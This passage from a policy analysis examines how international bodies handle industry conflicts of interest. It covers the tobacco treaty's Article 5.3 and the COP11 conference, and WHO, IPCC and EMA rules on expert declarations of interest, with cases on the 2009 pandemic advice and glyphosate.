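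The statement also says that WHO's "financial and programmatic challenges" should not weaken the rules. A shortage of money makes each company's offer more attractive to the manager deciding on it, and cuts may also leave fewer people to review the offers. An outright ban is less exposed to this pressure because a manager may not accept a tobacco company's grant, even to fill a gap in the budget.

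## Excluding an industry: the tobacco treaty's Article 5.3

WHO's staff may not deal with tobacco companies at all. Governments cannot ban all contact, because they have to tax cigarette makers, license them and inspect their factories. Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty (FCTC) therefore gives its parties (the member states and the European Union) a narrower duty that covers only tobacco policy. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, call this the first provision of its kind in an international treaty. Parties have had two decades to apply it, so it is probably the best test of what exclusion can achieve.

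### The article and the 2008 guidelines

Article 5.3 is a single sentence. When parties set and carry out public health policies on tobacco control, they "shall act to protect these policies" from the industry's commercial and other vested interests, in line with their own national law. The word "shall" makes the duty binding, but the sentence doesn't mention meetings, gifts, jobs or delegations, so a government could claim to comply while doing very little.

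The treaty's Conference of the Parties (COP) adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* in 2008. Their first principle is that the industry's interests and those of public health policy are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". The other three are that governments should be open and accountable when they deal with the industry, should require the same of the industry, and, because its products are lethal, should give it no incentives to set up or run its business.

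Below the principles are 34 specific recommendations, which give an official fairly clear instructions for most situations:

| Situation | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| A tobacco company asks for a meeting | Meet only when, and as far as, effective regulation strictly requires it. Hold the meeting in public where possible and publish records |
| It offers a draft law, or a voluntary code in place of a law | Refuse |
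| It offers to run a youth education programme | Refuse, and do not endorse the programme |
| It offers an official a gift, a payment or a free service | Refuse |
| An official owns shares in a cigarette maker | Declare the shares and sell them |
| An official plans to join the industry after leaving office | Inform the institution, for a set period after leaving |
| A company employee is a candidate for a tobacco-policy committee or a COP delegation | Choose somebody else |

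The recommendation on jobs after public office requires only notice, not a cooling-off period, so a former official could join a cigarette maker the month after leaving as long as they had notified their old ministry.

The recommendations apply to every branch of government and also cover front groups and others who work to further the industry's interests. Fooks and colleagues explain that this breadth matters because of "venue-shopping", in which a company that meets resistance in one part of government lobbies another. For example, a health ministry that refuses all meetings with the industry achieves little if the finance ministry, which wants the tax revenue, continues to meet with it.

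Some contact with the industry remains legitimate. For example, a customs officer who needs a manufacturer's shipping records to investigate cigarette smuggling can meet the company to get them. The officer should keep to that subject, and the government should publish a record of the meeting. If the company then proposes a joint anti-smuggling programme, the officer should decline, because the guidelines rule out partnerships and voluntary agreements.

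The guidelines carry less legal weight than the article. Their recommendations are worded as "should", and parties need only apply them "to the extent possible" under national law. But the COP adopted them to help parties meet a binding obligation, and it urges parties to go further. A government that ignores one recommendation has not necessarily broken the treaty, but if it ignores nearly all of them, it will struggle to explain what it has done to protect its policies. Enforcement depends on each party's courts, ombudsmen and staff rules, although the guidelines mention that the COP could consider a protocol (a further treaty) on Article 5.3.

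Campaigners often describe a stronger rule than the text contains. A leaflet for the 2025 conference, Corporate Accountability's *Parties should submit Declaration-of-Interest forms to protect against industry interference* (2025), claims that Article 5.3 and its guidelines, together with parts of the treaty's protocol on illicit trade, "prohibit the tobacco industry from having any role in policymaking". That may be the aim, but the text does not quite go that far, because it allows strictly necessary meetings.

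A few parties have written the article into national law. Fooks and colleagues report that Djibouti, Mongolia and the Philippines reproduced its wording, while Panama authorized its health ministry to set up a commission to monitor compliance. The Netherlands said only that it acted "within the spirit of the guidelines", and a Dutch youth anti-smoking foundation issued a legal summons alleging that the article was routinely ignored.

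### When the state owns the company

Some parties own a cigarette maker, and so have an institutional conflict of interest between health and revenue.

The guidelines apply to the whole tobacco industry, including state-owned companies. A party should treat its own company like any other when it makes tobacco policy. It should also keep policymaking separate from managing the company, and keep the company's representatives off its COP delegations. Government bodies should have no financial interest in the industry, except for the body that manages the state's holding. States without a tobacco company should not invest in one. States that already have one should ensure the investment does not stop them from fully implementing the treaty.

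None of these measures requires a state to sell its tobacco company. Separation keeps the company's managers away from the health ministry, but the treasury still receives the dividend, and a cabinet debating a tobacco tax must weigh the company's losses against smokers' health. A finance official on a COP delegation may never have worked for the company and still have good reason to protect it. The guidelines therefore address individuals' conflicts of interest better than the state's own.

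There is also little systematic evidence on whether states follow the three recommendations on state-owned tobacco companies. Fooks and colleagues left them out of their scoring because governments had privatized most of these companies. That is reasonable for a study of many countries, but it leaves out the states that still own tobacco companies and so have the most to lose.

### Four premises for exclusion

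The argument for excluding the industry has four premises: tobacco kills people who use it as intended, the industry's profits depend on that use, the industry has a documented record of deceiving governments, and regulators can get the facts they need without giving the industry a say in policy. If all four are true, consulting the industry has little benefit and a large risk.

For cigarettes, the claim about deaths is about as secure as any in public health. The dispute concerns vapes, nicotine pouches, heated tobacco and snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. Harm-reduction advocates want smokers to switch to these products, and GSTHR's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC)* (2023), an explainer from a harm-reduction project, treats consumer access to them as crucial to public health. Knowledge-Action-Change, the group behind the project, argues that they are significantly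 safer than cigarettes and that the treaty's hostility to them holds back progress. The European Union told the 2025 conference that the newer products harm health, particularly children's. Both sides may be right, since a vape can be better than cigarettes for a smoker but harm a teenager who would otherwise have used nothing. The premise is therefore weaker for a company that sells only vapes, but Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco also sell cigarettes.

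The claim about profits separates tobacco from most regulated industries. An aircraft manufacturer may resist an expensive safety rule, but it also loses business when its aircraft crash, whereas a cigarette maker loses business when tobacco policy succeeds. Advocates of harm reduction can answer that a company with a large vape business gains when smokers switch, so its interests partly overlap with public health. Such a company would have reason to support rules that move smokers to its vapes, but also to oppose rules that help them give up nicotine altogether.

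Tobacco farmers have a stronger claim to be heard than cigarette makers do. Their incomes also depend on sales, but their livelihoods are at stake, and the treaty urges parties to find them economically viable alternatives. SindiTabaco, a Brazilian industry union, has asked its government to consider 138,000 farmers and more than 525 municipalities that depend on the crop. It is hard to find out who speaks for farmers, however, because cigarette manufacturers set up and run the International Tobacco Growers' Association, according to *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, a University of Bath website that monitors the industry.

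The strongest argument for exclusion is probably the industry's record of deception. A conflict of interest alone would justify caution, but an honest company could still supply useful data. In a resolution cited in the guidelines, the World Health Assembly stated that the industry had spent years deliberately trying to undermine the work of governments and WHO against tobacco. The Assembly relied on an expert committee that had studied industry documents, which are better evidence than opponents' suspicions. Companies can reply that much of this happened long ago under other managers. Evidence about recent conduct is less complete and comes mostly from journalists and campaigners.

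The weakest premise is that regulators can get their facts elsewhere. The guidelines tell governments to require industry reports on production, market share, marketing, revenue and lobbying, and to penalize false answers, so a regulator can obtain a company's data without offering it a seat on a committee. But many governments have not built a system to do this. According to WHO's *Strengthening synergies between the World Health Assembly and the Conference* (2019), the COP asked for an expert group in 2018 to find out why so few parties had implemented the treaty's articles on testing and disclosing what tobacco products contain. Fooks and colleagues report that even Norway's finance ministry has used industry information about smuggling to set tax levels, despite doubts about the information's accuracy.

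Newer products make this problem worse because their manufacturers probably know more about them than anyone else. A 2025 article on the harm-reduction website Clearing the Air called for a re-evaluation of Article 5.3 and for leading journals to stop excluding industry-funded research. The treaty does not control what journals publish, but the concern about excluding research is valid for officials too, who may miss good evidence if they ignore company studies altogether. Officials who do read these studies need independent laboratories to check the results, and a poor country may have none.

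Another objection is that the same reasoning could exclude any industry. Supporters do hope to extend it. Corporate Accountability (2021) calls the treaty's transparency rules a "powerful precedent" for other international forums, and Fooks and colleagues meant their study to inform policy on climate, alcohol and food. But a company's financial interest in a rule does not by itself satisfy any of the four premises, so the argument applies to another industry, such as alcohol or AI, only to the extent that the premises hold for that industry.

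### Who funds the critics

Many of the groups that attack Article 5.3 or the conference have received tobacco money, often through an intermediary. Two intermediaries appear repeatedly in the funding details that Tobacco Tactics has collected. One is Global Action to End Smoking, a grant-maker funded by Philip Morris International, and the other is the Consumer Choice Center, a lobby group that has received tobacco industry funding.

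| Critic | Complaint | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-Action-Change | The treaty undermines safer nicotine products | Grants from Global Action to End Smoking |
| *Filter* magazine | The conference denies nicotine users a voice | Its publisher received $127,308 from Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 |
| World Vapers' Alliance | The conference is an echo chamber | The Consumer Choice Center set it up and funds it; British American Tobacco has reportedly funded it directly |
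| Clearing the Air | Parties should re-evaluate Article 5.3 | Support from the Consumer Choice Center |
| We Vape | The conference shuts out the public and the media | The Consumer Choice Center paid its founder's consultancy over $300,000 in 2023 and $522,000 in 2024 |
| Institute of Economic Affairs | The conference is a gathering of "anti-nicotine zealots" | A history of financial support from tobacco companies |
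| CAPHRA, an Asia-Pacific consumer coalition | Officials misuse Article 5.3 to exclude independent consumers | States that it is unfunded and has no industry ties |
| COPWATCH, a blog | The conference lacks transparency | Does not name its funders |

Tobacco Tactics supports tobacco control and is not neutral in choosing whom to list, but it cites tax returns for the largest sums. The critics also point to the money behind tobacco control. An article in *Filter* blamed "Bloomberg dollars", the charitable spending of the American billionaire Michael Bloomberg, for distorting the treaty.

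Such funding gives a critic a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the criticism wrong. CAPHRA's complaint deserves the most attention because it comes from a group that denies any industry link. The guidelines cover anyone who works "to further the interests" of the industry. A vaper who opposes a flavour ban out of personal conviction furthers those interests in practice, so an official could use the phrase to dismiss him. CAPHRA's own independence is open to question, however, because its director wrote a policy paper for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American lobby group that held a rival event in Geneva during the 2025 conference.

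### Observers and closed sessions

The COP can exclude organizations more easily than it can exclude delegates. An international or regional NGO must apply for observer status at least 90 days before a session, and its aims must fit the "spirit, purpose and principles" of the treaty, according to WHO FCTC's *Observers to the Conference of the Parties*. Intergovernmental organizations must also apply. The COP considers Article 5.3 when it decides on each application, and it can review any NGO's status at each regular session.

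In 2018 the COP added a list of criteria for its Bureau to use in judging applications. The Bureau is the small group of officers whom parties elect to run the conference. According to WHO's summary, the COP added the criteria because a growing number of applications came from the industry and its front groups. Bureau members must now also declare their own interests and follow a code of conduct.

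Public access to the treaty's conferences is a separate problem. Rossel predicted in *Let in the light*, an article in the trade magazine *Tobacco Reporter*, that the public and the media would be absent from the 2016 conference in India (COP7), as they had been from the two previous sessions. She also reported that people with any link to the industry had always found it hard to attend as public observers. Campaigners thought that too many of them had got in. Corporate Accountability (2018) asked parties at COP7 to abolish the public badge and let genuine members of the public, such as academics, attend through accredited NGOs.

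The COP has since become slightly more open. Under the WHO FCTC's *Amendments to the Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2024), accredited journalists may attend "open" sessions unless the COP decides otherwise, and the secretariat should broadcast plenary meetings live if parties do not object and funding and technology allow. The definition of an open session does not include the general public, and the broadcasting rule does not cover the committees, where delegates argue over the wording of draft decisions.

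Tobacco Reporter's *HPW Says ‘Industry Interference’ Stalled COP Decisions*, which covers the 2025 conference, presents the industry's view that open discussion with all interested parties would reduce the controversy. The COP could make its committees more open by broadcasting them, without letting companies speak. Broadcasting would also help the treaty's defenders, since voters could see whether their delegation was repeating a company's arguments. The drawback is that company lobbyists could also watch and text instructions to friendly delegates, though they can probably do this already if a contact in the room keeps them informed.

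### People whom states put on their delegations

A tobacco company can be represented at the COP without observer status if a government appoints its employees as delegates. The guidelines tell parties not to do this, but the COP has never found a firm way to enforce that advice.

Before 2016, the conference's practice was to bar delegates directly affiliated with the tobacco industry. Some parties challenged this practice at COP7. According to WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018), parties could not agree on whether to screen delegates and refuse them entry, or even whether to ask them for declarations of interests, and they took no decision.

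The following year Reuters published an investigation into how Philip Morris International had tried to influence the treaty. Corporate Accountability's *Maximizing transparency and tobacco industry accountability* describes it as an in-depth exposé of the industry's tactics at COP7 and credits it with helping to push parties to act. It may well have helped, but the COP had already asked its Bureau in 2014 to consider ways to make delegations more transparent.

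The next conference, COP8 in Geneva in 2018, produced a compromise. The Bureau's draft asked NGOs to complete a declaration form and invited everyone else to do so voluntarily. The delegates' form mainly stated that the person had not worked for the industry in the past five years and had no professional relationship with it or funding from it. Devex, a news site on international development, called the voluntary part a loophole. Bialous, a tobacco-control researcher, told Devex that more transparency about who attended would still help.

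The adopted decision is somewhat firmer than the draft on this point. When a party names its delegation, it must now state that it "has observed Article 5.3" and "has been mindful" of the recommendations against industry delegates, as quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*. The individual form remains optional for parties. Observers, journalists and members of the public must go through screening.

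This is a weak safeguard. A government can be mindful of a recommendation and still not follow it. The state makes the statement, so a delegate with a consulting contract may never have to sign anything. Corporate Accountability reports that many governments, but not all, submitted their statements before the 2021 conference. The main benefit is that a government that sends a tobacco employee has put a misleading assurance in writing, and journalists can hold it to that assurance.

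States have reasons not to go further. They choose their own representatives, and if the secretariat could refuse a delegate for ties to industry, governments would worry that it might later refuse one for other reasons. The secretariat's staff would also have to turn away delegates from the states they work for.

Before each session, the Bureau examines delegates' credentials, the documents in which a government names its representatives. The report on the 2025 check (WHO FCTC, 2025) addresses whether these papers conform to the rules of procedure. Delegates with incomplete papers may still take part provisionally until the COP decides. The check was not designed to screen for tobacco industry ties, so a tobacco lobbyist with a proper letter from a foreign minister would have valid credentials.

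It is also hard to tell who has a conflict of interest. A trade official who argues against a flavour ban may have been influenced by a cigarette maker, or may believe that the ban would encourage smuggling. A government is entitled to hold that view and to send someone who shares it. A ban on company employees would exclude the obvious cases but miss an official who had taken the company's advice in their own country.

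### How far governments have applied the guidelines

Fooks and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of compliance. They started with the implementation reports that parties must file under the treaty, and found usable ones for 155 of the 179 parties. They compared these with national laws, codes of conduct, World Bank data on conflict-of-interest rules and other documents. For each party, they checked 24 of the 34 recommendations and gave one point for each that the party had fully or partly implemented by January 2015.

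On average, parties had implemented only 16 percent of the recommendations. Of the 128 parties with at least one relevant measure, 106 had acted on fewer than eight recommendations and only eight parties had acted on more than half. Many measures were general rules on civil servants' gifts, shares or second jobs that happened to match a recommendation, rather than responses to the treaty.

Governments' tobacco-specific rules usually covered the health ministry but not other departments, and rarely mentioned third parties who act for the industry. In every region, most parties to the treaty had no rules on meetings with tobacco companies; the share ranged from 59 percent in the Americas to 89 percent in Africa. Governments that disclosed meetings typically published the date, the names and the broad topic, but not what anyone said.

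The method could have understated or overstated compliance. Party reports are a poor source, and when the researchers emailed 104 governments to follow up, only 15 replied. They relied on Google Translate for some of the reports, and they could easily have missed unwritten habits, such as a ministry always refusing the industry's calls. All this would make compliance look worse than it was. But a party earned a full point for partial action, which would make compliance look better. Neither problem seems large enough to turn 16 percent into a respectable figure. However, the data are more than ten years old, and some parties have surely tightened their rules since.

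The study measures rules rather than influence, so it cannot show that a country with twelve recommendations in force has less industry interference than a country with two. The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index covers government behaviour more directly, and Corporate Accountability cites it as evidence that interference has continued since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Tobacco-control groups compile the index and are on one side of the dispute, so it is more useful as a guide to particular incidents than as a neutral measure.

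A second study, *Towards 'a balanced delegation' or enhancing global health governance* (Plotnikova, Hill and colleagues, 2018), used official meeting records to examine who attends the conference. It found that the proportion of delegates from health ministries and national tobacco-control offices had declined. Companies lobbying for more trade and finance officials on delegations could explain the decline, but so could governments recognising that the treaty affects taxes, customs and farming. Attendance was also correlated with stronger tobacco policies at home, but this may be because governments that care about tobacco control are more likely to send delegates.

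The same study found that overall attendance had fallen. Without high participation from poorer countries, attendance at several meetings would have fallen below the 66 percent of parties needed to make decisions. This suggests a practical limit on strictness, because a conference at risk of losing its quorum has a reason to avoid disputes over who may attend.

### COP11 in Geneva

The eleventh conference, COP11, met in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025. More than 1,600 people registered and 160 parties took part, according to the Health Policy Watch news report *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025).

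There is good evidence of lobbying before the conference. A Honduran government webpage, which Tobacco Tactics quotes, describes a meeting with British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and one of its subsidiaries "with the aim of coordinating the country's position at COP 11". The government also invited written contributions from the private sector. Honduras was at least open about the meeting, but it is hard to see why a government would strictly need to plan its negotiating position with cigarette makers in order to regulate effectively.

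Lobbying can also fail, as it did in Brazil's case. SindiTabaco attended a meeting of the national commission that implements the treaty. Politicians and industry representatives then travelled to Geneva, where the conference refused them access, and they met Brazil's ambassador to the UN several times instead. The Brazilian delegation still proposed a draft on newer nicotine products, the most disputed subject, that encouraged parties to take additional measures against nicotine addiction.

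Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a rival draft, which Sassmannshausen describes as echoing the industry's narrative. An alliance of tobacco-control groups gave the delegation its "Dirty Ashtray Award". The country had already proposed a working group on harm reduction at the previous conference, and industry-funded groups had been publishing articles that urged other Caribbean governments to follow its example. This does not prove that a company wrote the draft, since a small state may have reached the same conclusion as the industry for its own reasons.

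Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a public-health organization, made the complaint about delegations. He told Sassmannshausen that industry interference was at an "unprecedented level" and that the composition of delegations was "a bit out of control". The article names no delegates and gives no figures to support this, so it remains an allegation. Andrew Black, the acting head of the secretariat, promised in response to use the available guidelines and resources to prevent undue interference before the next conference.

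Parties left two agenda items unfinished. One covered regulating and disclosing the contents of tobacco products, and the other covered protecting measures against nicotine addiction from the industry "in light of the tobacco industry's narrative on 'harm reduction'". The wording of the second title already favoured one side of the debate. The Council of the European Union's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC)* (2025), an official account for EU health ministers, confirms that both items will go to the next conference. Neither appears among the 14 decisions in WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025). A proposal to ban plastic cigarette filters also failed to win enough support.

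The timetable contributed to the delays, which campaigners blame on the industry. WHO FCTC's *Journal No. 5* (2025), the conference's daily programme, indicates that delegates opened the item on product contents only on Thursday and had not yet reached harm reduction when they stopped that evening. They had two days left for a subject that had divided the parties for years. Black said that "many, many hours of debate" had failed to produce a consensus. When delegates insist on consensus, a company that wants to prevent a decision needs to persuade only a few governments, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it persuaded them or they already opposed the decision.

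Parties did adopt decisions on environmental harm, the industry's legal liability, domestic funding and stricter measures for the future, and they kept all 29 accredited NGOs as observers. According to the EU account, a voluntary scheme for parties to review each other's implementation of the treaty could not start because too few of them expressed interest. The two unfinished items are due to return at COP12 in Yerevan, Armenia, in 2027.

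## Declarations of interest by experts and staff

The parties to the tobacco treaty decided that they could make policy without cigarette makers, but few intergovernmental bodies could exclude every expert with a tie to industry. Many specialists in vaccines, pesticides or energy have advised a company, run a laboratory on its grants or patented something it sells. Intergovernmental bodies therefore ask experts to list these ties on a declaration of interests and then decide what each expert may do. Many ask the same of their senior staff. Declarations only work if people complete them fully and the body acts on what they disclose.

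### What WHO asks its experts

WHO requires a declaration from anyone who advises it in a personal capacity on a standard, a guideline or the evaluation of a product. According to WHO's guidelines for expert declarations, these advisers include committee members, peer reviewers and temporary advisers who write working papers. Observers, company representatives and government delegates do not fill in the declaration form.

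The questions on WHO's form, which dates from 2014, cover different periods and amounts:

| What the expert must list | Period | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and consulting for a body with an interest in the subject | Past four years | None |
| Research grants and other funding | Past four years | None |
| Equipment, assistants, paid travel and other support in kind | Past four years | More than $1,000 overall |
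| Shares and business interests | Current | More than $5,000 overall |
| Patents, pending applications and technical know-how | Current | None |
| Testimony for a company, or an office in which the expert defended a position | Past three years | None |
| Any tie to the tobacco industry | Past four years | None, even if irrelevant to the meeting |

Experts must declare the interests of their partners and children as well as their own. They must also mention any sibling, close colleague or university department that they know the outcome could affect. WHO counts a research institution as a commercial entity if it gets much of its money from companies with an interest in the subject. If an expert leaves out the value of an interest, WHO assumes that it is significant.

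The four-year limit means experts don't have to reconstruct a whole career, but it can leave out a long relationship. A scientist who advised a manufacturer for ten years and stopped five years ago could answer "no" to the question about consulting. If the scientist thinks the relationship matters, they may still disclose it under the general question at the end about anything else that might seem to affect objectivity.

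WHO calls consulting income "significant" when one company pays an expert more than $5,000 in a calendar year. An expert could therefore earn $4,900 a year from each of three competing companies without any of that income counting as significant. But WHO also tells reviewers to consider the number of interests as well as their value, so a careful reviewer would notice the three incomes.

### Review, outcomes and publication

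The officer responsible for the meeting reads the form alongside the expert's CV. If a declared interest is trivial, unrelated or long expired, the officer records this and sends the invitation. Otherwise, the officer discusses the case with the unit head and technical colleagues. They weigh the interest's likely influence against the measures available to protect the decision, and consider whether someone else could do the work.

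There are four possible outcomes:

- Full participation: the expert takes part as normal, and WHO discloses the interest to the other participants and in the final report.
- Partial participation: the expert leaves while the group considers the topics that the interest affects.
- Evidence only: the expert presents research and answers questions, but has no part in the decision.
- Exclusion: the expert takes no part at all.

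WHO considers disclosure insufficient if a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" might conclude that an expert's interest had tainted the work. In that case, WHO should limit the expert's participation or exclude the expert. It also asks units to aim for a committee on which the chair and most members have no potential conflict.

As with FENSA, the people who want an outside expert's help are the first to judge whether they may have it. WHO's ethics office provides some protection. Under the general guidelines, officers consult it when in doubt, but WHO's manual requires them to consult it whenever someone proposed for a guideline group declares a potential conflict. When WHO excludes a guideline expert from a topic, it also withholds the documents on that topic. Company employees may supply information only if WHO cannot produce a valid guideline without it.

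The completed forms are confidential, and the unit must keep them for at least ten years. WHO publishes a summary of each relevant interest, usually giving a description or range instead of the exact sum. If someone later questions the objectivity of the work, the Director-General may release the contents of a form after consulting the expert. Units must publish the names and short biographies of proposed advisers at least two weeks before a new group's first meeting, so outsiders can report anything the advisers left out. A senior official can request a waiver.

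WHO has not always published full information about conflicts of interest in its guidelines. *Reporting of declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines* (2017) examined 176 guidelines, 157 of which reported on outside contributors' declarations. In 25 of those, WHO had collected declarations but did not state whether anyone had a conflict. Another 57 acknowledged conflicts, but 12 of these did not explain how WHO had managed them. The study measured only reporting, so it does not show whether any of the experts influenced a recommendation.

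### A consulting fee and a patent

Suppose WHO is writing a guideline on treating a parasitic worm infection and wants to invite a pharmacologist who earned $8,000 last year from a company that makes one of the drugs. She also holds a patent on a slow-release version of that drug.

The expert must declare both the fee and the patent. The fee is recent, and it counts as significant because it was more than $5,000 from one company in one year. Patents must be declared whatever their value, and she should explain whether hers is still in force, who has a licence and whether she receives royalties.

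If the fee were her only interest, WHO might publish it and let her take part fully, although a stricter reviewer would keep her out of the discussion of that company's drug. The patent is more serious because a favourable recommendation could directly increase its value. WHO would probably exclude her from all decisions on the drug but let her help with the sections on diagnosis and other medicines. If she knew the slow-release trials better than anyone else, the group could question her about them and then decide without her. If the guideline dealt with that drug alone, she would have little left to do, and WHO should look for someone else.

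The published guideline should then name the company, describe the consultancy as significant, mention the patent and say which decisions she missed. It would leave out the $8,000 fee, but readers would know enough to ask questions.

### Confidential forms at the IPCC

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011, after critics attacked its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, for advising green-energy companies and sitting on their boards. He replied that he had given away all the money. In March 2010, by the IPCC's account, he and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for the panel's leaders and for all authors, review editors and staff responsible for the content of reports. The chair of the review told a United Nations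 press conference that past controversies were outside its remit, so the review did not settle the argument about Pachauri.

The need to recruit volunteer scientists influenced the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy from the start. An IPCC task group studied the rules that international organizations apply to their salaried staff and judged them inappropriate for volunteers and a potential barrier to participation. According to an IPCC background paper, the InterAcademy Council had suggested following the US National Research Council's policy, which uses confidential forms and regular confidential discussions of conflicts and bias.

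Under the IPCC policy, authors submit their disclosure forms to the elected leaders of their working group. A standing Conflict of Interest Committee reviews the leaders themselves and handles appeals and difficult cases. Its members are the panel's elected executives and two legal experts from the UN environment and weather agencies. Members withdraw from their own cases but still judge close colleagues. An expert can resolve a conflict by selling the investment that causes it or by withdrawing from the relevant discussions. The secretariat destroys the forms five years after the end of the assessment cycle. The public learns of a particular conflict only when the committee allows an author to stay despite it.

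The panel's early experience does not support the argument that confidentiality makes people more candid. In a review of its own system, the IPCC (2016) reported that all its leaders had submitted forms, but that many forms contained very little. The form had three yes-or-no questions and stated that financial interests under $10,000 would not normally be significant. Before the 2015 elections, so many nominees answered "No" three times without explanation that the committee wrote to their governments, and then to the nominees, to ask for more information. It eventually used CVs to check some answers. The form now has nine parts, with separate questions on consulting, research support, investments, patents and testimony. Specific questions like these probably encourage candour more than a promise of confidentiality does.

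The committee spent most of its time on conflicts involving governments rather than companies. Some IPCC leaders also represented their countries at the UN climate negotiations. The committee advised one co-chair not to negotiate on topics she worked on for the panel, and advised the secretariat to seat the panel's executives away from their national delegations when governments met to approve a report. A form designed to find shareholdings would not have revealed these conflicts, and the current version includes a question about positions in other climate bodies.

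According to its latest report, the IPCC committee reviewed 46 updated forms from the panel's leaders and identified no conflict of interest (IPCC, 2026). The panel may elect people without conflicts. The result could also reflect the narrow definition of a conflict, which requires a direct and material gain, or colleagues' reluctance to find fault with each other. Outsiders can't read the forms, so they can't tell which of these explains the result.

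### A public database at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency is an EU agency that evaluates medicines. It is not an intergovernmental body of the kind described so far, but it relies on outside experts in much the same way. Since 2011 it has published their signed declarations in an online database. The agency decides what an expert may do based on the type of interest, how recent it is and the task. Most past interests restrict an expert for three years, but a person who led the development of a medicine at a company can never help evaluate it.

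If the pharmacologist from the earlier example worked for the agency, a journalist could read about her consultancy and look for other payments in public records. At WHO, the journalist would normally see a summary after the committee had finished. At the IPCC, the journalist would probably see nothing if the pharmacologist withdrew from the relevant discussions.

A public database therefore allows much better checking. Its effect on how much experts disclose is harder to predict. Some may leave out an embarrassing tie because strangers will read about it, but an omission is also riskier when a rival company or a former colleague can spot it. The main drawback of publication is probably that it makes experts harder to recruit. National regulators nominate many of the agency's experts, who take part as an extension of their jobs. An unpaid IPCC author has less reason to put private finances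 online, especially in a field where opponents look for ways to discredit scientists.

WHO compromises by naming people in advance but publishing only their relevant interests. The weakness of this approach is that the public relies on the secretariat to decide which interests are relevant.

### The 2009 pandemic advice

WHO declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009. The declaration activated vaccine contracts that some governments had signed. The H1N1 virus proved milder than many officials had feared, and critics asked whether vaccine and drug makers had influenced WHO's advice.

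Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter's *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, examined WHO guidance from 2004 that encouraged governments to consider stockpiling antiviral drugs. Scientists who wrote important parts of the guidance had done paid work for companies that made those drugs, including Roche, the maker of Tamiflu. Some had disclosed the payments in journal articles, but WHO did not mention the payments in the guidance.

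WHO had also kept secret the names of the emergency committee members who advised its Director-General, Margaret Chan, on the pandemic. It argued that secrecy protected them from outside pressure, but the secrecy also prevented anyone outside WHO from checking their ties while their advice still mattered. WHO published the names and declared interests in August 2010, when it announced that the pandemic was over. Chan denied that commercial interests had ever influenced her decisions.

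An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed WHO's response and reported in May 2011. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance or of companies influencing WHO's decisions. But it criticized the secrecy about the emergency committee and concluded that WHO's procedures for disclosing and managing experts' conflicts were not robust or open enough.

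These findings are compatible with the *BMJ* article, which documented payments and poor disclosure but did not prove that a payment had changed the advice. The Fineberg committee relied largely on documents and interviews, which could reveal an improper instruction but would be unlikely to reveal a scientist's slight preference for a drug he had been paid to discuss. If WHO had published the interests in 2004, governments could at least have sought a second opinion before buying.

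WHO now names the members of its emergency committees when it convenes them. It also revised its policy on declarations. According to WHO (2014), the new version refined the definitions, gave clearer guidance on assessing conflicts and moved responsibility from the legal office to the ethics office. Under the current rules, the antiviral specialists would have to declare their payments, and WHO would have to publish those payments and consider excluding the specialists from advising on stockpiling.

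### The 2016 meeting on glyphosate

A dispute about the weedkiller glyphosate tested the revised rules. In March 2015, WHO's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In May 2016, the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, an expert group that WHO runs with the UN's food agency, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through people's diet. Both conclusions could be correct, because the cancer agency considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the joint meeting estimates the risk from the amounts people eat.

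Days before EU governments were due to discuss glyphosate's licence, Arthur Neslen reported in the *Guardian* that the chair of the joint meeting, Alan Boobis, was also vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a company-funded research organization. The co-chair sat on the board of a related ILSI body. In 2012 ILSI received $500,000 from Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, and a slightly larger sum from a pesticide trade association. Boobis answered that his ILSI positions were unpaid and that he held them as a public-sector scientist. WHO stood by the meeting. The experts had completed their declarations, and the secretariat had identified no conflicts of interest.

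WHO's declaration form covers unpaid posts as well as paid ones, and ILSI appears to fit its definition of a commercial entity, so the lack of a salary did not by itself exempt Boobis's post from the rules. WHO could still have judged that an unpaid post at an institute with many corporate funders gave him little reason to favour one company's product. That view is defensible, and the European Food Safety Authority had reached a similar conclusion about glyphosate and cancer the year before, so his involvement is weak evidence that the science was wrong.

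His role as chair is harder to defend. WHO asks its units to choose a chair who is free from any "real or perceived" conflict, and many people would perceive one in a senior post at an institute that the manufacturer helps to fund. The secretariat said that it had found no conflicts, but outsiders could not tell from its statement how it had reached that conclusion. If it had published a short account of the ILSI posts and its reasons for accepting them, it would have answered part of the criticism before the *Guardian* made it.

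### Experiments on disclosure

Publishing an interest helps only if people respond to it sensibly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Student "estimators" saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value. Student "advisers" examined the jars more closely and sent the estimators a suggested figure. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others more when the estimator guessed high. In the second case, they told only some estimators about the adviser's incentive.

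| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

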